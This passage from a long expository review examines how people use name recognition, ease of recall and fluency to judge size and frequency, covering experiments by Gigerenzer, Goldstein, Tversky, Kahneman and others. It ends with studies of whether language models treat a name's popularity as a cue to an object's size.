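| Recognition and population | .60 | .66 |

Larger cities get more coverage, and people recognise the cities that get more coverage. If the newspaper were the only link between population and recognition, the bottom figure in each column would be roughly the product of the two above it (.55 for German cities and .62 for American ones). The measured values are slightly higher, as one would expect if people also hear of cities through television, travel and conversation.

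Recognition of a city follows its newspaper coverage more closely than its population. Essen, Dortmund and San Jose are large cities that appeared in newspapers less often, and were recognised by fewer people, than their populations would suggest. A Chicagoan who follows the rule and has heard of Heidelberg but not Dortmund will call Heidelberg larger, although Dortmund has several times as many people. Others who read the same newspapers are likely to make the same mistake, so these errors don't cancel out when many people answer.

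Recognition can be strongly connected to success even where that seems unlikely. Gigerenzer and Goldstein describe a study in which Serwe and Frings set out to show that recognition would fail to predict tennis matches, since players rise and fall faster than their reputations. They asked German amateur players which of the men competing at Wimbledon they recognised, and the amateurs had heard of about half. Picking the player whom more amateurs recognised gave the right winner in 72% of matches, compared with 69% for the tournament's seedings and 66% and 68% for the two official rankings. Another team found much the same for the 2005 tournament.

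Advertisers, and anyone else who can change what people hear about, can make recognition a misleading cue. In an experiment that Gigerenzer and Goldstein cite, people tasted peanut butter from three jars, one with a familiar brand name and two with unfamiliar ones. When the familiar jar held a low-quality product, 73% still preferred it. When a better product was in a jar with an unfamiliar label, only 20% chose it, although most people had preferred that product in a blind tasting. Participants were stating preferences rather than estimating a quantity, but the label's familiarity had nothing to do with the jar's contents.

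### What people do when they recognise only one object

The rule's accuracy doesn't show that people use it, so Goldstein and Gigerenzer tested whether they do. They gave 22 Chicago students every pair from the 25 or 30 largest German cities (300 or 435 questions each) and had them mark the names they recognised. When students recognised only one city in a pair, they chose it 90% of the time on average, with individual rates ranging from 73% to 100%.

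The researchers also rescored the answers as if the test had covered only the 29 largest cities, then the 28 largest, and so on down to two. Using only the recognition data, the formula for *f*(*n*) correctly predicted whether accuracy would rise or fall at 26 of the 28 steps.

Neither result shows that recognition caused the choices. An American who has heard of Munich probably also knows that it has an airport, a famous beer festival and a football club, all of which suggest a large city. Someone who adds up everything they know would usually choose Munich too.

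In their next experiment, Goldstein and Gigerenzer tried to set recognition against other knowledge. They taught 21 students that nine of the 30 largest German cities have a team in the top football division, and that cities with a team are larger than cities without one in 78% of pairs. The students also learned the names of four well-known cities with teams and four without. The critical questions paired a familiar city that had no team with a city the student had never heard of. The students chose the familiar city in 273 of 296 cases, or 92%, and 12 of the 21 did so every time. The researchers had picked the pairs so that the unfamiliar city was larger in half of them, so the students were not simply picking the right answers.

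This is the experiment that supporters of the rule lean on most, and it is weaker than it looks. The students knew that the familiar city had no team, but they didn't know whether the unfamiliar one had. By Goldstein and Gigerenzer's own figures there was a 5 in 22 chance that it did. If it did, it was larger with probability .78, and if not, football gave no reason to prefer either city. The football evidence alone therefore makes the unfamiliar city the larger with probability

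(5/22) × .78 + (17/22) × .50 ≈ .56

By contrast, Goldstein and Gigerenzer put recognition validity at about .8 for Chicago students judging German cities. A student who carefully weighed both pieces of evidence would still have chosen the familiar city. The result is therefore evidence that people give recognition some weight, but it doesn't show whether they ignore the football evidence or consider it and find it too weak.

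### The conditions for success

By 2011 the rule had been the subject of dozens of articles, and Gigerenzer and Goldstein set out more exactly where it should apply.

To be a useful cue, recognition needs a validity (α) well above .5. Because α is a proportion of pairs, it can only be calculated for a defined reference class, such as all the contestants at Wimbledon. Pohl adds that α depends on the people judging as well as the objects being judged. It will differ between the 20 largest Italian cities and those ranked 21 to 40, and between people who live near Italy and people who don't.

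The questions also have to be a representative sample of that class. A quizmaster who looks for surprising pairs can make a valid cue useless, and people may not notice. In one of Pohl's experiments, recognition had a validity of only .49 for a selected set of mountains, yet participants still chose the mountain they recognised in 89% of cases. But when Gigerenzer and Goldstein asked audiences outside the United States about Detroit and Milwaukee, a few people who had never heard of Milwaukee chose it because they suspected a trick question. The need for a representative sample corresponds to the premise that a model's questions come from the same distribution as its corpus.

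People must also work from memory, where they can recall facts about a city only if they have heard of it. If a brochure or computer screen supplies facts about an unfamiliar city, recognition becomes one piece of information among several. Finally, people must have come to recognise the names naturally, before they entered the laboratory. An experimenter who repeats invented names makes them familiar without the link to the criterion that can come from newspapers or conversation. Outside the laboratory, too, the rule becomes less accurate the more often people think they recognise names they have never encountered.

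Validity, a defined class and representative questions directly affect whether the rule gives right answers. Memory and natural recognition instead define the situations that Gigerenzer and Goldstein say their theory covers, and so determine which experiments count against it.

### Does recognition override everything else?

The values of α and *f*(*n*) describe how well the rule would perform if someone followed it, so they do not depend on whether people actually do. The dispute is over the psychological claim that people judge by recognition alone and use nothing else they know about the familiar object.

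Oppenheimer (2003), in *Not so fast! (and not so frugal!)*, objected that the early experiments had used large cities, so people who recognised a city also tended to know that it was large. He paired towns near Stanford University, such as Sausalito and Milpitas, with invented cities such as "Heingjing" and "Rhavadran". In the 81 cases where people recognised only the real town, they judged it the larger 37% of the time. A second experiment used places famous for something other than size, including Chernobyl, Nantucket and Timbuktu. People chose them as the larger in slightly over 40% of 410 cases, again significantly below chance.

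Gigerenzer and Goldstein reply that someone who knows a town is small has direct knowledge of the criterion and can deduce the answer, so they are not making an inference. This is sensible as psychology and explains the result for the local towns, but it is a retreat from the 2002 article. Oppenheimer tested a prediction published there, that people will choose an object they recognise even when they might recognise it because it scores low.

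They reply to the second experiment that invented cities belong to no real reference class, so the recognition validity can't be known. This is correct, and it means the experiment can't show whether following recognition would have been a good idea. But the reply doesn't explain why participants chose as they did. Oppenheimer had removed nine invented names that made people in a pilot study suspicious, and most participants presumably took the questions with the remaining names for ordinary questions about cities.

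Oppenheimer's invented names may themselves have suggested size, since a name that sounds Chinese might suggest a city of millions. McCloy and Beaman (2004), in *The Recognition Heuristic*, paired these names with medium-sized English towns and gave 50 people one minute to answer 49 questions. One participant reported deliberately choosing foreign-sounding names, assuming those places must be larger than the local towns. However, Oppenheimer got the same result when he looked only at pairs that seemed to come from one country, such as Chernobyl and "Svatlanov".

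McCloy and Beaman suspected that people follow recognition when they are in a hurry. In their experiment, 23 of the 50 participants chose the recognised town more often than chance would explain, and six chose it less often. A new group was asked which town was smaller rather than larger, which should make no difference to someone who judges size by recognition. Only 10 of the 42 people in that group followed the rule reliably, and seven did the reverse. There was no group without time pressure, so the experiment can't show that haste was responsible. It does show that people differ a great deal and that the wording of the question affects whether they follow the rule.

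Newell and Shanks (2004), in *On the Role of Recognition in Decision Making*, asked whether recognition has a special status or is just one cue among others. Participants chose which invented companies to invest in. The experimenters made some names familiar by repeating them, and participants could buy further information. People chose the repeated name in 88% of cases when repetition was a good guide (validity .80) and in 62% when it was a poorer one (.65). Gigerenzer and Goldstein reply that the task involved neither judgement from memory nor natural recognition.

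The reply is well supported on memory, because an article they published in 1996 restricted the theory to inference from memory, years before the criticism. But as Pohl points out, their own research broke both rules. The students in the football experiment could consult their notes throughout, and the Munich residents acquired their recognition in the laboratory. If breaking these rules means that Newell and Shanks's results don't count against the theory, then the football and Munich experiments can't count fully in its favour.

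*Recognition is used as one cue among others* (Richter and Späth, 2006) met the conditions much better. Richter and Späth taught German participants which familiar American cities have an international airport, then paired those cities with unfamiliar ones. Participants chose the familiar city 98% of the time if it had an airport, 95% if they had learned nothing about its airport, and 82% if they had learned that it had none. Richter and Späth concluded that people weigh recognition against other evidence.

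Gigerenzer and Goldstein asked for the individual data and found that the average of 82% was misleading because it hid differences between participants. Even when the familiar city had no airport, most participants chose it in 97% to 100% of cases, while a minority seemed to guess or follow some other strategy. This reply largely succeeds, since the claim that everybody shifts a little when contrary evidence appears is wrong for these participants.

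They go too far in arguing that if most people traded recognition off against stronger contrary evidence, most should have chosen the familiar city about 0% of the time. The airport cue did correlate more strongly with population than recognition did, with a rank correlation of .71 against .56. But a participant who knew that the familiar city lacked an airport still didn't know whether the unfamiliar city had one. As in the football experiment, that uncertainty weakens the contrary evidence, so a person who weighed all the evidence could reasonably have chosen the familiar city.

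More contrary evidence reduces people's reliance on recognition a little. In *The recognition heuristic in memory-based inference*, Pachur, Bröder and Marewski (2008), two supporters of the theory and one sceptic, used British cities about which participants knew up to three facts suggesting a small population. In two of their experiments, 46% and 48% of participants still chose the familiar city every time, as the rule requires.

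### Counting choices is not enough

Hilbig and Pohl (2008), in *Recognizing Users of the Recognition Heuristic*, criticised the measure that most of these studies rely on, the share of cases in which people choose the recognised object. This share overstates how often people use the rule, because they can make the same choice in other ways.

Guessing alone makes people choose the recognised object more often than they use the rule. If someone follows the rule in a share *r* of cases and tosses a coin in the rest, they will choose the recognised object in a share *r* + (1 − *r*)/2 of cases. Someone who chooses it 70% of the time is therefore following the rule in only 40% of cases, and someone who chooses it 90% of the time is following the rule in 80%. Choices based on other knowledge inflate the observed rate further.

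Hilbig and Pohl instead compare pairs where the recognised object is the right answer with pairs where it is wrong. Someone who uses recognition alone can't tell these apart, so they should choose the recognised object equally often in both. In the experiment, people chose the recognised city 82% of the time when it was right and 76% when it was wrong, so they must have known something else that helped them. When Hilbig and Pohl made the same comparison for each individual, the results suggested that most were not relying on recognition alone.

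Gigerenzer and Goldstein call the difference slight and say that nobody has identified the extra knowledge. They also complain that critics reject the heuristic without proposing a model that predicts choices better. It is fair to ask future research for such a model, but even without one, the difference should be zero apart from chance if recognition alone determined the choices. We can't tell from the six-point difference how much the extra knowledge contributed, or whether it was direct knowledge of population, which the theory allows people to use.

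In a study of large cities, people chose the recognised city in 96% of pairs when they knew something else about it and in 86% when they knew only its name. The further knowledge may explain the difference, but recognition was also more valid in the first kind of pair (.81 against .74), so people may have relied on recognition more where it was more accurate.

### Do the restrictions protect the theory?

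Several critics came to think that the conditions for a fair test of the theory kept changing. Glöckner and Bröder observe in *Cognitive integration of recognition information and additional cues in memory-based decisions* that most studies with contrary results were later criticised for violating some precondition. Hilbig (2010) argues in *Precise models deserve precise measures* that the preconditions, taken seriously, leave few situations in which the theory can be tested at all. Pohl finds some of the preconditions hard to satisfy together, because teaching people contrary facts makes their knowledge artificial, while relying on facts they already know leaves the experimenter unsure what those facts are.

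The fullest statement of the charge is in Marewski, Pohl and Vitouch (2011), *Recognition-based judgments and decisions*, a joint editorial by researchers who disagreed with one another. Vitouch, who wrote the relevant part, says that some critics saw a textbook case of a theory immunised against refutation, because each failed prediction led to a new auxiliary assumption and the core was never threatened. He adds that the claim that people use a heuristic wherever it suits the environment is circular unless one can specify separately how they choose it. He also warns against rejecting contrary evidence because it comes from outside the original domain while accepting favourable evidence from equally far outside it.

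The charge is partly right. It is wrong about the restriction to memory, which was in print in 1996, although Vitouch notes that the better-known 2002 article was less clear about it. It is right about knowledge of the criterion, since Gigerenzer and Goldstein predicted in 2002 the opposite of what they later accepted. It is partly right about the requirement of a reference class, because the original definition of α mentions one, but Gigerenzer and Goldstein didn't spell out until 2011 what follows if participants don't know what the class is.

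The theory is still testable under these restrictions. A researcher can measure α, check that people are working from memory and draw a fair sample of pairs before looking at any choices. In the studies that Gigerenzer and Goldstein list as meeting their main conditions, with a reported α of at least .80 and no contrary fact supplied, people chose the recognised object in 81% to 96% of cases, although the rate could have been much lower.

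The restrictions are a bigger problem for the claim that recognition overrides other cues. If the theory applies only where recognition is highly valid, contrary evidence will rarely be strong enough to outweigh it. People who ignore contrary evidence and people who weigh it will then nearly always make the same choice, which makes it hard to find out whether anyone follows the rule strictly.

One way round this is to specify rival models fully and test which best predicts people's choices. Gigerenzer and Goldstein cite a 2010 study of judgements about elections and city populations, in which none of the five models that combined recognition with other cues predicted better than recognition alone. Pohl cites a test with the opposite outcome, in which a model that integrates all the available evidence best described 77.5% of participants, and the recognition heuristic at most 7.5%. Participants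 in that experiment could see the cues for both objects, including the one they had never heard of.

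## Ease of recall as a cue in human judgement

The recognition heuristic can't help someone who has heard of both objects in a question. Nearly everyone has heard of strokes and car accidents, for example, so a person who doesn't know which kills more people needs another cue. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people use the availability heuristic, judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples or associations come to mind, or would if they tried to recall them.

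Repetition strengthens associations in memory. A person who uses the availability heuristic infers the number of repetitions from the strength of the association. Tversky and Kahneman considered ease of recall a valid cue in general, because frequent events are usually easier to recall than rare ones. But they expected relying on it to cause systematic errors, because other things also affect recall.

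People can judge how easy it would be to recall examples without recalling them. In one experiment, students had seven seconds to estimate how many members of a category, such as flowers or Russian novelists, they could name in two minutes. Across 16 categories, the average estimate correlated .93 with the average number that students named.

Availability differs from recognition in being a matter of degree. Someone who has heard of Munich but not Bottrop only needs to notice whether each name is familiar. Strokes and car accidents are both familiar, so comparing them means judging which brings more examples to mind, or brings them more easily. Recognition also doesn't require recall, as someone else may recognize the name Bottrop on seeing it but be unable to come up with it unprompted.

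### Letters and famous names

Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people to judge whether each of the consonants K, L, N, R and V appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words with at least three letters, and to estimate the ratio. All five are more common in third place, but 105 participants chose first place for most of the letters, and the median estimate for every letter was that it comes first twice as often as third. Paying people for accuracy in another version of the experiment made no difference. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that words beginning with K come to mind more easily than words with K in third place.

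In another experiment, people listened to a recording of 39 names. The names belonged either to 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men or to 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 99 listeners whether they had heard more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Another 86 listeners wrote down all the names they could remember. On average they recalled 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others. This experiment is stronger than the one on letters because nobody in that one measured how easily participants could think of the words.

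The same reasoning applies to how often two things occur together. Participants heard pairs of personality traits, with each pair repeated one to four times. Some pairs were related in meaning, such as "selfish–greedy", and others were not, such as "clumsy–mature". Given the first word, people recalled the second in 41% of the related pairs and 19% of the unrelated ones. A separate group judged that the related pairs had occurred slightly more often, although both kinds had occurred equally often. People seem to have judged how often a pair occurred by how strongly its words were associated, but the words' related meanings had also strengthened that association.

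### Number of examples or felt ease

"Ease" can mean two things here. The listeners may have noticed that the famous names came to mind more readily, or they may have recalled about 12 famous names and 8 others and compared the totals. Most experiments can't distinguish the two because anything that makes recall easier usually also increases the amount recalled.

Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1990), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, separated the effect of how many examples people recall from the effect of how easily they recall them. They asked 40 students to describe either 6 or 12 occasions on which they had behaved assertively, or the same numbers for unassertive behaviour. Six examples were easy to find and twelve were hard. The students then rated their own assertiveness on ten-point scales. Those who had described 12 assertive occasions gave themselves a lower average rating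 than those who had described 6 (5.2 against 6.3), although they would have rated themselves higher if they had gone by the number of examples. For unassertive behaviour, the average was higher after 12 examples than after 6 (6.2 against 5.2). Students seem to have concluded that they couldn't be very assertive if examples were so hard to find.

The result was only marginally significant, but it recurred in a second experiment with 158 students. In that experiment, two judges rated a sample of the last examples people had written and found that those who had to find 12 had not ended up listing weak ones.

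In a third experiment, 78 students listened to meditation music while they recalled examples. The researchers told some students that the music made assertive behaviour easier to remember, and others that it made unassertive behaviour easier to remember. Some students could therefore attribute the ease or difficulty of finding examples to the music. The table shows average self-ratings on a nine-point scale, where higher means more assertive.

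| Examples recalled | Music couldn't explain the ease or difficulty | Music could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 assertive | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| 12 assertive | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| 6 unassertive | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| 12 unassertive | 4.4 | 4.0 |

When students had no other explanation for how recall felt, they again rated themselves as less assertive after recalling 12 assertive examples than after 6. When they could attribute the feeling to the music, they rated themselves as more assertive after 12. Each figure comes from only nine or ten people, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single comparison.

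These experiments concern people's judgements of their own character. *The availability heuristic revisited* describes a similar test of frequency estimates, with 28 students. The students gave the lowest estimates when they thought something irrelevant had helped them recall examples, and the highest when they thought it had hindered them.

Attempts to repeat the original finding have had mixed results. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) combined many studies that compared recalling a few examples with recalling many. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) reports that they found a moderate effect, about 0.4 standard deviations, even after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. But a direct replication in a large, nationally representative sample failed, and so did the first preregistered one, which had 661 participants.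 These two failures deserve considerable weight, because many of the studies in the combined analysis were small and such corrections are uncertain. People do generally find it harder to recall 12 examples than 6, but it is much less certain that this difficulty changes their judgement.

### Judged causes of death

The best-known application of availability is to the risks people fear. In 1978 Lichtenstein and colleagues asked American students how many people die each year from each of 41 causes. *Judgments of Risk Frequencies* (Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser, 2005) describes the results and reports a similar study in Germany. The American students knew roughly which causes were common and which were rare. When given two causes, participants picked the more frequent one 73.7% of the time.

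They overestimated rare causes of death, such as botulism and tornadoes, and underestimated common ones, such as strokes. They also judged some causes to be far more frequent than others that killed almost as many people. For example, car accidents caused about 1.5 times as many deaths as diabetes, but students put the ratio at about 350.

Lichtenstein and colleagues attributed both patterns to availability. If people recall about as many deaths from a rare cause as from a common one, their estimates for the two will be too close together. If dramatic deaths are easier to recall than undramatic ones, people will overestimate accidents relative to diseases.

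The German estimates came from 45 students. These are some of the medians, with the true yearly averages for the late 1990s.

| Cause of death | Deaths a year | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Venomous bite or sting | 20 | 80 |
| Homicide | 800 | 1,000 |
| Motor vehicle accidents | 8,028 | 13,500 |
| Suicide | 11,670 | 1,603 |
| Diabetes | 21,820 | 400 |
| Stroke | 47,276 | 10,000 |
| Heart disease | 410,869 | 50,000 |

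News coverage may distort people's judgements of how common different causes of death are, because newspapers report murders but usually not deaths from diabetes. Hertwig and colleagues cite a 1979 study by Combs and Slovic in support of the common view that coverage shapes how people perceive risk. They also counted how often German newspapers mentioned deaths from each cause. The ranking by mentions had a correlation of .74 with the ranking by actual deaths, so coverage is a fair guide to which causes are more common. It is a poorer guide to how much more common they are, with an ordinary correlation of only .43.

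Availability became the standard explanation for these errors, but Hertwig and colleagues point out that researchers had usually applied it after seeing the results. When they asked 40 people to list deaths among their family, friends and acquaintances, the number recalled from each cause had a rank correlation of .77 with the true number. This contradicts the assumption that people recall about as many deaths from rare causes as from common ones.

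### Regression toward the mean

The tendency to overestimate low frequencies and underestimate high ones has a simpler explanation. Suppose someone has an accurate but blurred memory of how often things happen. The blur makes extreme memories suspect: a remembered number that is unusually high is more likely to be too high than too low. The best estimate therefore lies between the remembered value *r* and the average *m*. If the true values and the errors of memory both follow bell curves, it is

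estimate = *m* + *k*(*r* − *m*), where *k* = *V*/(*V* + *E*)

*V* is the variance of the true values, and *E* is the variance of the errors. The person should trust memory completely when it is perfect, since *E* is then zero, but if memory is useless, *k* is close to zero and the best estimate is the average.

Because annual death counts range from a handful to hundreds of thousands, it is reasonable to apply the formula to their logarithms. Suppose a typical cause kills 1,000 people a year and *V* and *E* are equal, so that *k* is one half. Someone who remembers a cause as killing 10 people should estimate 100, and someone who remembers 100,000 should estimate 10,000. These estimates look biased when plotted against the true numbers, although they make the best use of an unreliable memory. A language model with little information about a case does something similar when it relies on the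 overall distribution of answers.

Random error can look like a bias. When Hertwig and colleagues predicted people's estimates from the true numbers, rare causes seemed overestimated and common ones underestimated. When they predicted the true numbers from the estimates, the pattern reversed. This happens whenever two measures are imperfectly correlated. The two curves weren't perfect mirror images, so random error may not account for the whole pattern.

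Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998) applied this idea to the letter experiment in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*. Tversky and Kahneman had deliberately chosen five consonants that are more common as the third letter of a word than as the first, whereas 12 of the 20 English consonants are more common as the first. Someone who knew only that most consonants are more common as the first letter would have got all five wrong.

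Sedlmeier and colleagues asked German speakers whether each of 13 letters, including vowels, was more common in first or second place. They also measured availability directly by having one group list as many words as they could in ten seconds with a letter in a given position, and another group produce a single such word as fast as possible. For every letter, people produced a word faster when the letter was in first place, and they listed at least as many words for first place as for second. If people judged by availability, they should rarely have judged second place more common.

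The rival hypothesis was that people keep track of each letter's actual frequency but pull their estimates towards 50%:

estimate = actual − .7 × (actual − 50%)

The researchers took .7 from an earlier study of letter frequencies. In German, G comes first rather than second 98.9% of the time, so the predicted estimate is about 65%. R comes first only about 20% of the time, so its predicted estimate is 41%.

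In all three experiments, estimates followed this formula more closely than either measure of availability. In the largest, 390 students each judged one letter. The correlation-like measure of fit was .65 for the formula, .45 for speed of recall and .35 for number of words recalled. None of the four consonants that are more common in second place received a median estimate above 50%. The formula fitted best even when participants had just spent 90 seconds per letter producing words, which should have encouraged them to judge by availability.

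This is good evidence against availability as a general account of how people judge letters, but it doesn't fully explain Tversky and Kahneman's result. Pulling an estimate towards 50% can't move it past 50%, yet most of their participants chose the wrong position for each of the five letters. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that participants may have failed to ignore one- and two-letter words, or that the unusual selection of consonants misled them. In the only other English replication they know of, participants judged ten consonants. They were right about all five that are more common in first place, and about N, R and V, but wrong about K and L. So some of the original error may be real, though it is smaller than the famous example suggests.

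### Comparing explanations of risk judgements

Hertwig and colleagues tested four explanations of how people decide which of two risks is more common. People might count cases among people they know, judge by how easily they process each risk's name, remember the true frequencies shifted slightly towards the mean, or know only the average for a broad category such as accidents or diseases. The first experiment used newspaper mentions as a proxy for ease of processing. The table gives the rank correlation between each explanation's predictions and the proportion of people choosing each risk.

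| Basis of the prediction | Mixed causes of death | Cancers | Infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases among acquaintances | .67 | .64 | .40 |
| True frequencies, pulled towards the mean | .67 | .66 | .49 |
| Newspaper mentions | .43 | .80 | −.25 |
| Category average | .21 | – | – |

Counting cases and remembering frequencies did about equally well overall. Newspaper mentions predicted choices best for cancers but very poorly for infections, so coverage alone can't explain how people judge risks.

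The two leading explanations succeed on different questions. Regression leaves the order of the frequencies unchanged, so it can't predict that most people will choose the rarer risk. Most people did so in 199 of the 736 pairs in the first two experiments. Counting cases among acquaintances correctly predicted 162 of these majority errors, but it also predicted 74 that didn't occur. Regression also can't explain why German students estimated that car accidents kill 34 times as many people as diabetes, when diabetes kills nearly three times as many as car accidents.

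Counting recalled cases predicted individual choices with 78% accuracy for cancers and about 63% for infections. But it applied to only 24% of pairs, because many participants couldn't recall anyone with either disease. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that people switch strategies, relying on cases they know when they can and otherwise on a general sense of frequency or familiarity. This would explain why no single mechanism fits well everywhere, but it is hard to test without a rule for when people switch.

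### The fluency heuristic

Availability was hard to test partly because Tversky and Kahneman never specified how to measure ease of recall. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, Schooler and Hertwig offered a precise version in 2005, called the fluency heuristic. A person who recognises two objects infers that the one they recognised faster scores higher on whatever is being judged. The heuristic covers cases where the recognition heuristic doesn't apply and requires no other knowledge about the objects.

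The rule works through the same chain as recognition. Larger cities get more news coverage, and each further encounter with a name strengthens readers' memory of it, so they recognise it faster. In the study of risks, people recognised diseases faster if newspapers mentioned them more often. The rank correlation between mentions and recognition time was −.42 for cancers and −.47 for infections. For the earlier link, between the number of cases and the number of mentions, the correlations were .44 for cancers and .23 for infections.

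Fluency validity is the counterpart of recognition validity for pairs in which a person recognises both objects, but one noticeably faster than the other. It is the share of those pairs in which the object recognised faster scores higher on the criterion. Hertwig, Herzog, Schooler and Reimer studied it in 2008 for American cities, large German companies, best-selling music artists, highly paid athletes and the world's richest people. Recognition speed was informative about the criterion in all five domains, but much less so for the companies and music artists.

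They also found that people can usually tell which of two names they recognised faster if the difference exceeds about 100 milliseconds. When the rule applied, people chose the object it favoured two thirds to three quarters of the time, and more often when the difference in speed was larger. As with recognition, guessing inflates these figures. Someone who followed the rule in only a third of cases and guessed in the rest would, on average, match it two thirds of the time.

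In the study of risks, speed predicted choices less accurately, with 69.8% correct for cancers and 56.6% for infections. These figures include pairs where a participant recognised only one of the diseases, so they don't isolate the effect of speed.

Anything that makes a name easier to process can mislead people who judge by how quickly they process it. In experiments that Hertwig and colleagues cite, people were more likely to think an unknown person was famous if they had read the name earlier, and repeated statements seemed more likely to be true. Repetition in the laboratory is unrelated to whether a person is famous or a statement is correct, but the fluency it adds feels the same as fluency from years of reading.

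### Why some forgetting helps

Schooler and Hertwig used ACT-R, a computer model of human memory, to argue that forgetting can improve judgements. They built both heuristics into the model, in which memories grow stronger with each encounter and fade with time, so names that a person rarely meets tend to be forgotten first.

Forgetting can help someone who uses the recognition heuristic, because the heuristic applies only when they recognise one name and not the other. The eldest of the three Parisian sisters knew all 100 German cities and scored 60%. If she forgot 50 of the names, mostly those of smaller cities, and her recognition validity became .8, she would do as well as the middle sister, who scored nearly 68%. If she forgot 50 names at random, recognition would be unrelated to size, and her score would fall to about 52%. (Both figures assume that she is still right 60% of the time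 when she recognises both cities.) Forgetting helps only when people tend to forget the names they have encountered least often, and those names tend to belong to smaller cities.

Forgetting helps the fluency heuristic in a different way. In ACT-R, retrieval slows more and more steeply as a memory weakens. Suppose retrieval takes twice as long when a memory has half its strength, and a person retrieves one name in 100 milliseconds and another in 150. The 50-millisecond difference is too small to notice reliably. Once both memories have faded to half their strength, the times are 200 and 300 milliseconds, and the person can just about tell which was faster. If the memories fade much further, the person may not recognise either name and will have to guess. The heuristic therefore works best with a moderate amount of forgetting.

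### When ease of recall is a good guide

Ease of recall is a good guide to frequency when people have met examples in proportion to how often they occur, remember each kind about equally well, and can search their memory for each kind equally easily.

People's own acquaintances are often a better guide than the news to how common a risk is. In the study of risks, the number of cases people recalled from their social circle had an ordinary correlation with the true number of .87 for mixed causes of death, .72 for cancers and .66 for infections. The correlations for newspaper mentions were .43, .59 and .21. Editors select events that will interest readers, whereas acquaintances mostly die of common causes. But few people know enough others to have met a case of a rare disease. Adding cases from the news enlarges their sample but biases it towards what editors select, and they may not correct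 for this. A language model has no acquaintances to draw on and samples only from what people chose to write down.

Vividness can distort recall even when someone has encountered a representative set of examples. Everyone who listened to the recordings of names heard all 39, but the famous ones were easier to remember. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that vividness has little effect on recall of deaths among acquaintances, because people remember the death of someone they know whether the cause was a plane crash or a heart attack. Recency can have a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman note that seeing an overturned car by the roadside temporarily makes an accident seem more likely, although one more crash barely changes the risk.

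Some kinds of example are also easier to search for, whatever their frequency. Tversky and Kahneman asked people how many different committees of a given size could be formed from ten people. Ten people can form 45 committees of two and 45 of eight, because choosing two members also determines the eight left out. But people gave lower estimates for larger committees. Ten people divide easily into five separate pairs, while any two committees of eight share at least six members and are hard to tell apart.

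The same problem arises when someone recalls cases by their outcome instead of by the group they want to judge. Tversky and Kahneman describe a clinician judging whether a depressed patient is likely to attempt suicide. The clinician should think of similar patients and ask how many made an attempt, but patients who did are easier to remember. Suppose the clinician has treated 1,000 depressed patients, 30 of whom attempted suicide, and that 5 patients without depression also made an attempt. A clinician who recalls only the attempts will find that 30 of the 35 patients, or 86%, were depressed, and may conclude that depression signals a high risk, although only 3% of the depressed patients attempted suicide.

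## Whether models treat a well-known name as a sign of size

People can use a familiar name as a guide to a city's size because larger cities get more news coverage. A language model could do something similar only if larger cities appear more often in its training corpus, the model learns how common each name is, and this affects its answer when someone asks which city is larger. Researchers have studied all three conditions, though rarely in the same experiment.

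### Choices that contradict the model's own numbers

Lehmann and colleagues ran the fullest test of whether fame affects models' answers about size. They took up to 1,000 of the most-viewed entries in each of ten categories from Wikidata, a public database, and had ten open models compare them in pairs. The models had 1 billion to 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which is small by the standards of late 2026. The team presented each pair to a model in 12 ways, using three wordings for choosing the larger item and three for choosing the smaller, each with the names in both orders.

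They also asked each model, in three wordings, for the quantities themselves, such as a river's length, and kept its most confident answer. They could then compare how often the model's direct choices were right with how often its numbers put the pair in the right order.

Ranking pairs by the models' numbers was consistently and substantially more accurate than using their direct choices. The smallest models' direct choices were barely better than chance, even where their numbers contained useful information. Larger models chose better, but not always because they had more knowledge. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave numbers that ranked pairs more accurately than those of much bigger models, yet their direct choices were worse.

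The comparison makes the models' numerical answers look slightly more accurate than they were, because when a reply contained several figures, the researchers kept the one closest to the truth. They had told the models to answer briefly, so replies with several figures were probably too rare to explain the gap.

### Separating fame from knowledge

A model that says Everest is higher than some obscure peak may know both heights or may be going by fame. To separate the two, Lehmann and colleagues recorded four things about each question:

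- whether the larger item was also the more popular one, judged by page views
- whether the larger item came first in the question
- whether the larger item's name was more closely associated with words such as "longest" or "tallest"
- whether the model's own numbers put the pair in the right order

These can combine in 16 ways. The researchers kept the same number of questions for each combination and discarded the rest. The more popular item was the larger one in exactly half of the remaining questions, whether or not the model had learned the numbers and whichever name came first.

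The study measured each cue's influence with a risk ratio, which is the model's accuracy when the cue points to the right answer divided by its accuracy when the cue points to the wrong one. A ratio of 1 means the cue makes no difference.

| Cue | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| Popularity | about 1.1 to 1.25 |
| Association with words for "large" | about 1.05 to 1.15 |
| Order of mention | the strongest shortcut in every model, almost 2 in Qwen3-1.7B |
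| The model's own numbers | about 1.5 in the largest models |

The popularity effect is consistent but small. Suppose a model is right 66% of the time when the more popular item is larger and 55% of the time when it is smaller, a ratio of 1.2. The model then picks the more popular item as the larger one in 66% of the first group of questions and 45% of the second, which averages 55.5%. Even with a ratio of 1.25, this average can't exceed 60%, and it reaches 60% only if the accuracies are 100% and 80%. A model that always picked the more popular item would be right on every question in the first group and none in the second.

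The ratios above 1 suggest that models associate fame with size, as people do. A general tendency to produce common names is unlikely to explain them. When the popular item was larger, that tendency would help a model name the larger item but hurt it equally when it had to name the smaller. Half the wordings required the smaller item, so the two effects would roughly cancel.

The ratios depend on a model's baseline accuracy (a rise from 50% to 60% gives 1.2, but a rise from 80% to 90% gives only 1.125), so they don't show which models rely on fame most. Balancing also controls only for the four factors the team measured. They calculate that an unmeasured factor could explain away the popularity effect if it were linked to both popularity and accuracy by a ratio of somewhere between 1.1 and 1.6. Page views are also only a stand-in for how often a name appears in a corpus.

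### How often fame gives the right answer

Balancing deliberately breaks the natural link between fame and size, so that going by fame gives the right answer half the time. Balancing can show how much a model relies on fame, but not whether relying on it is a good idea, because fame was often a more useful cue before balancing.

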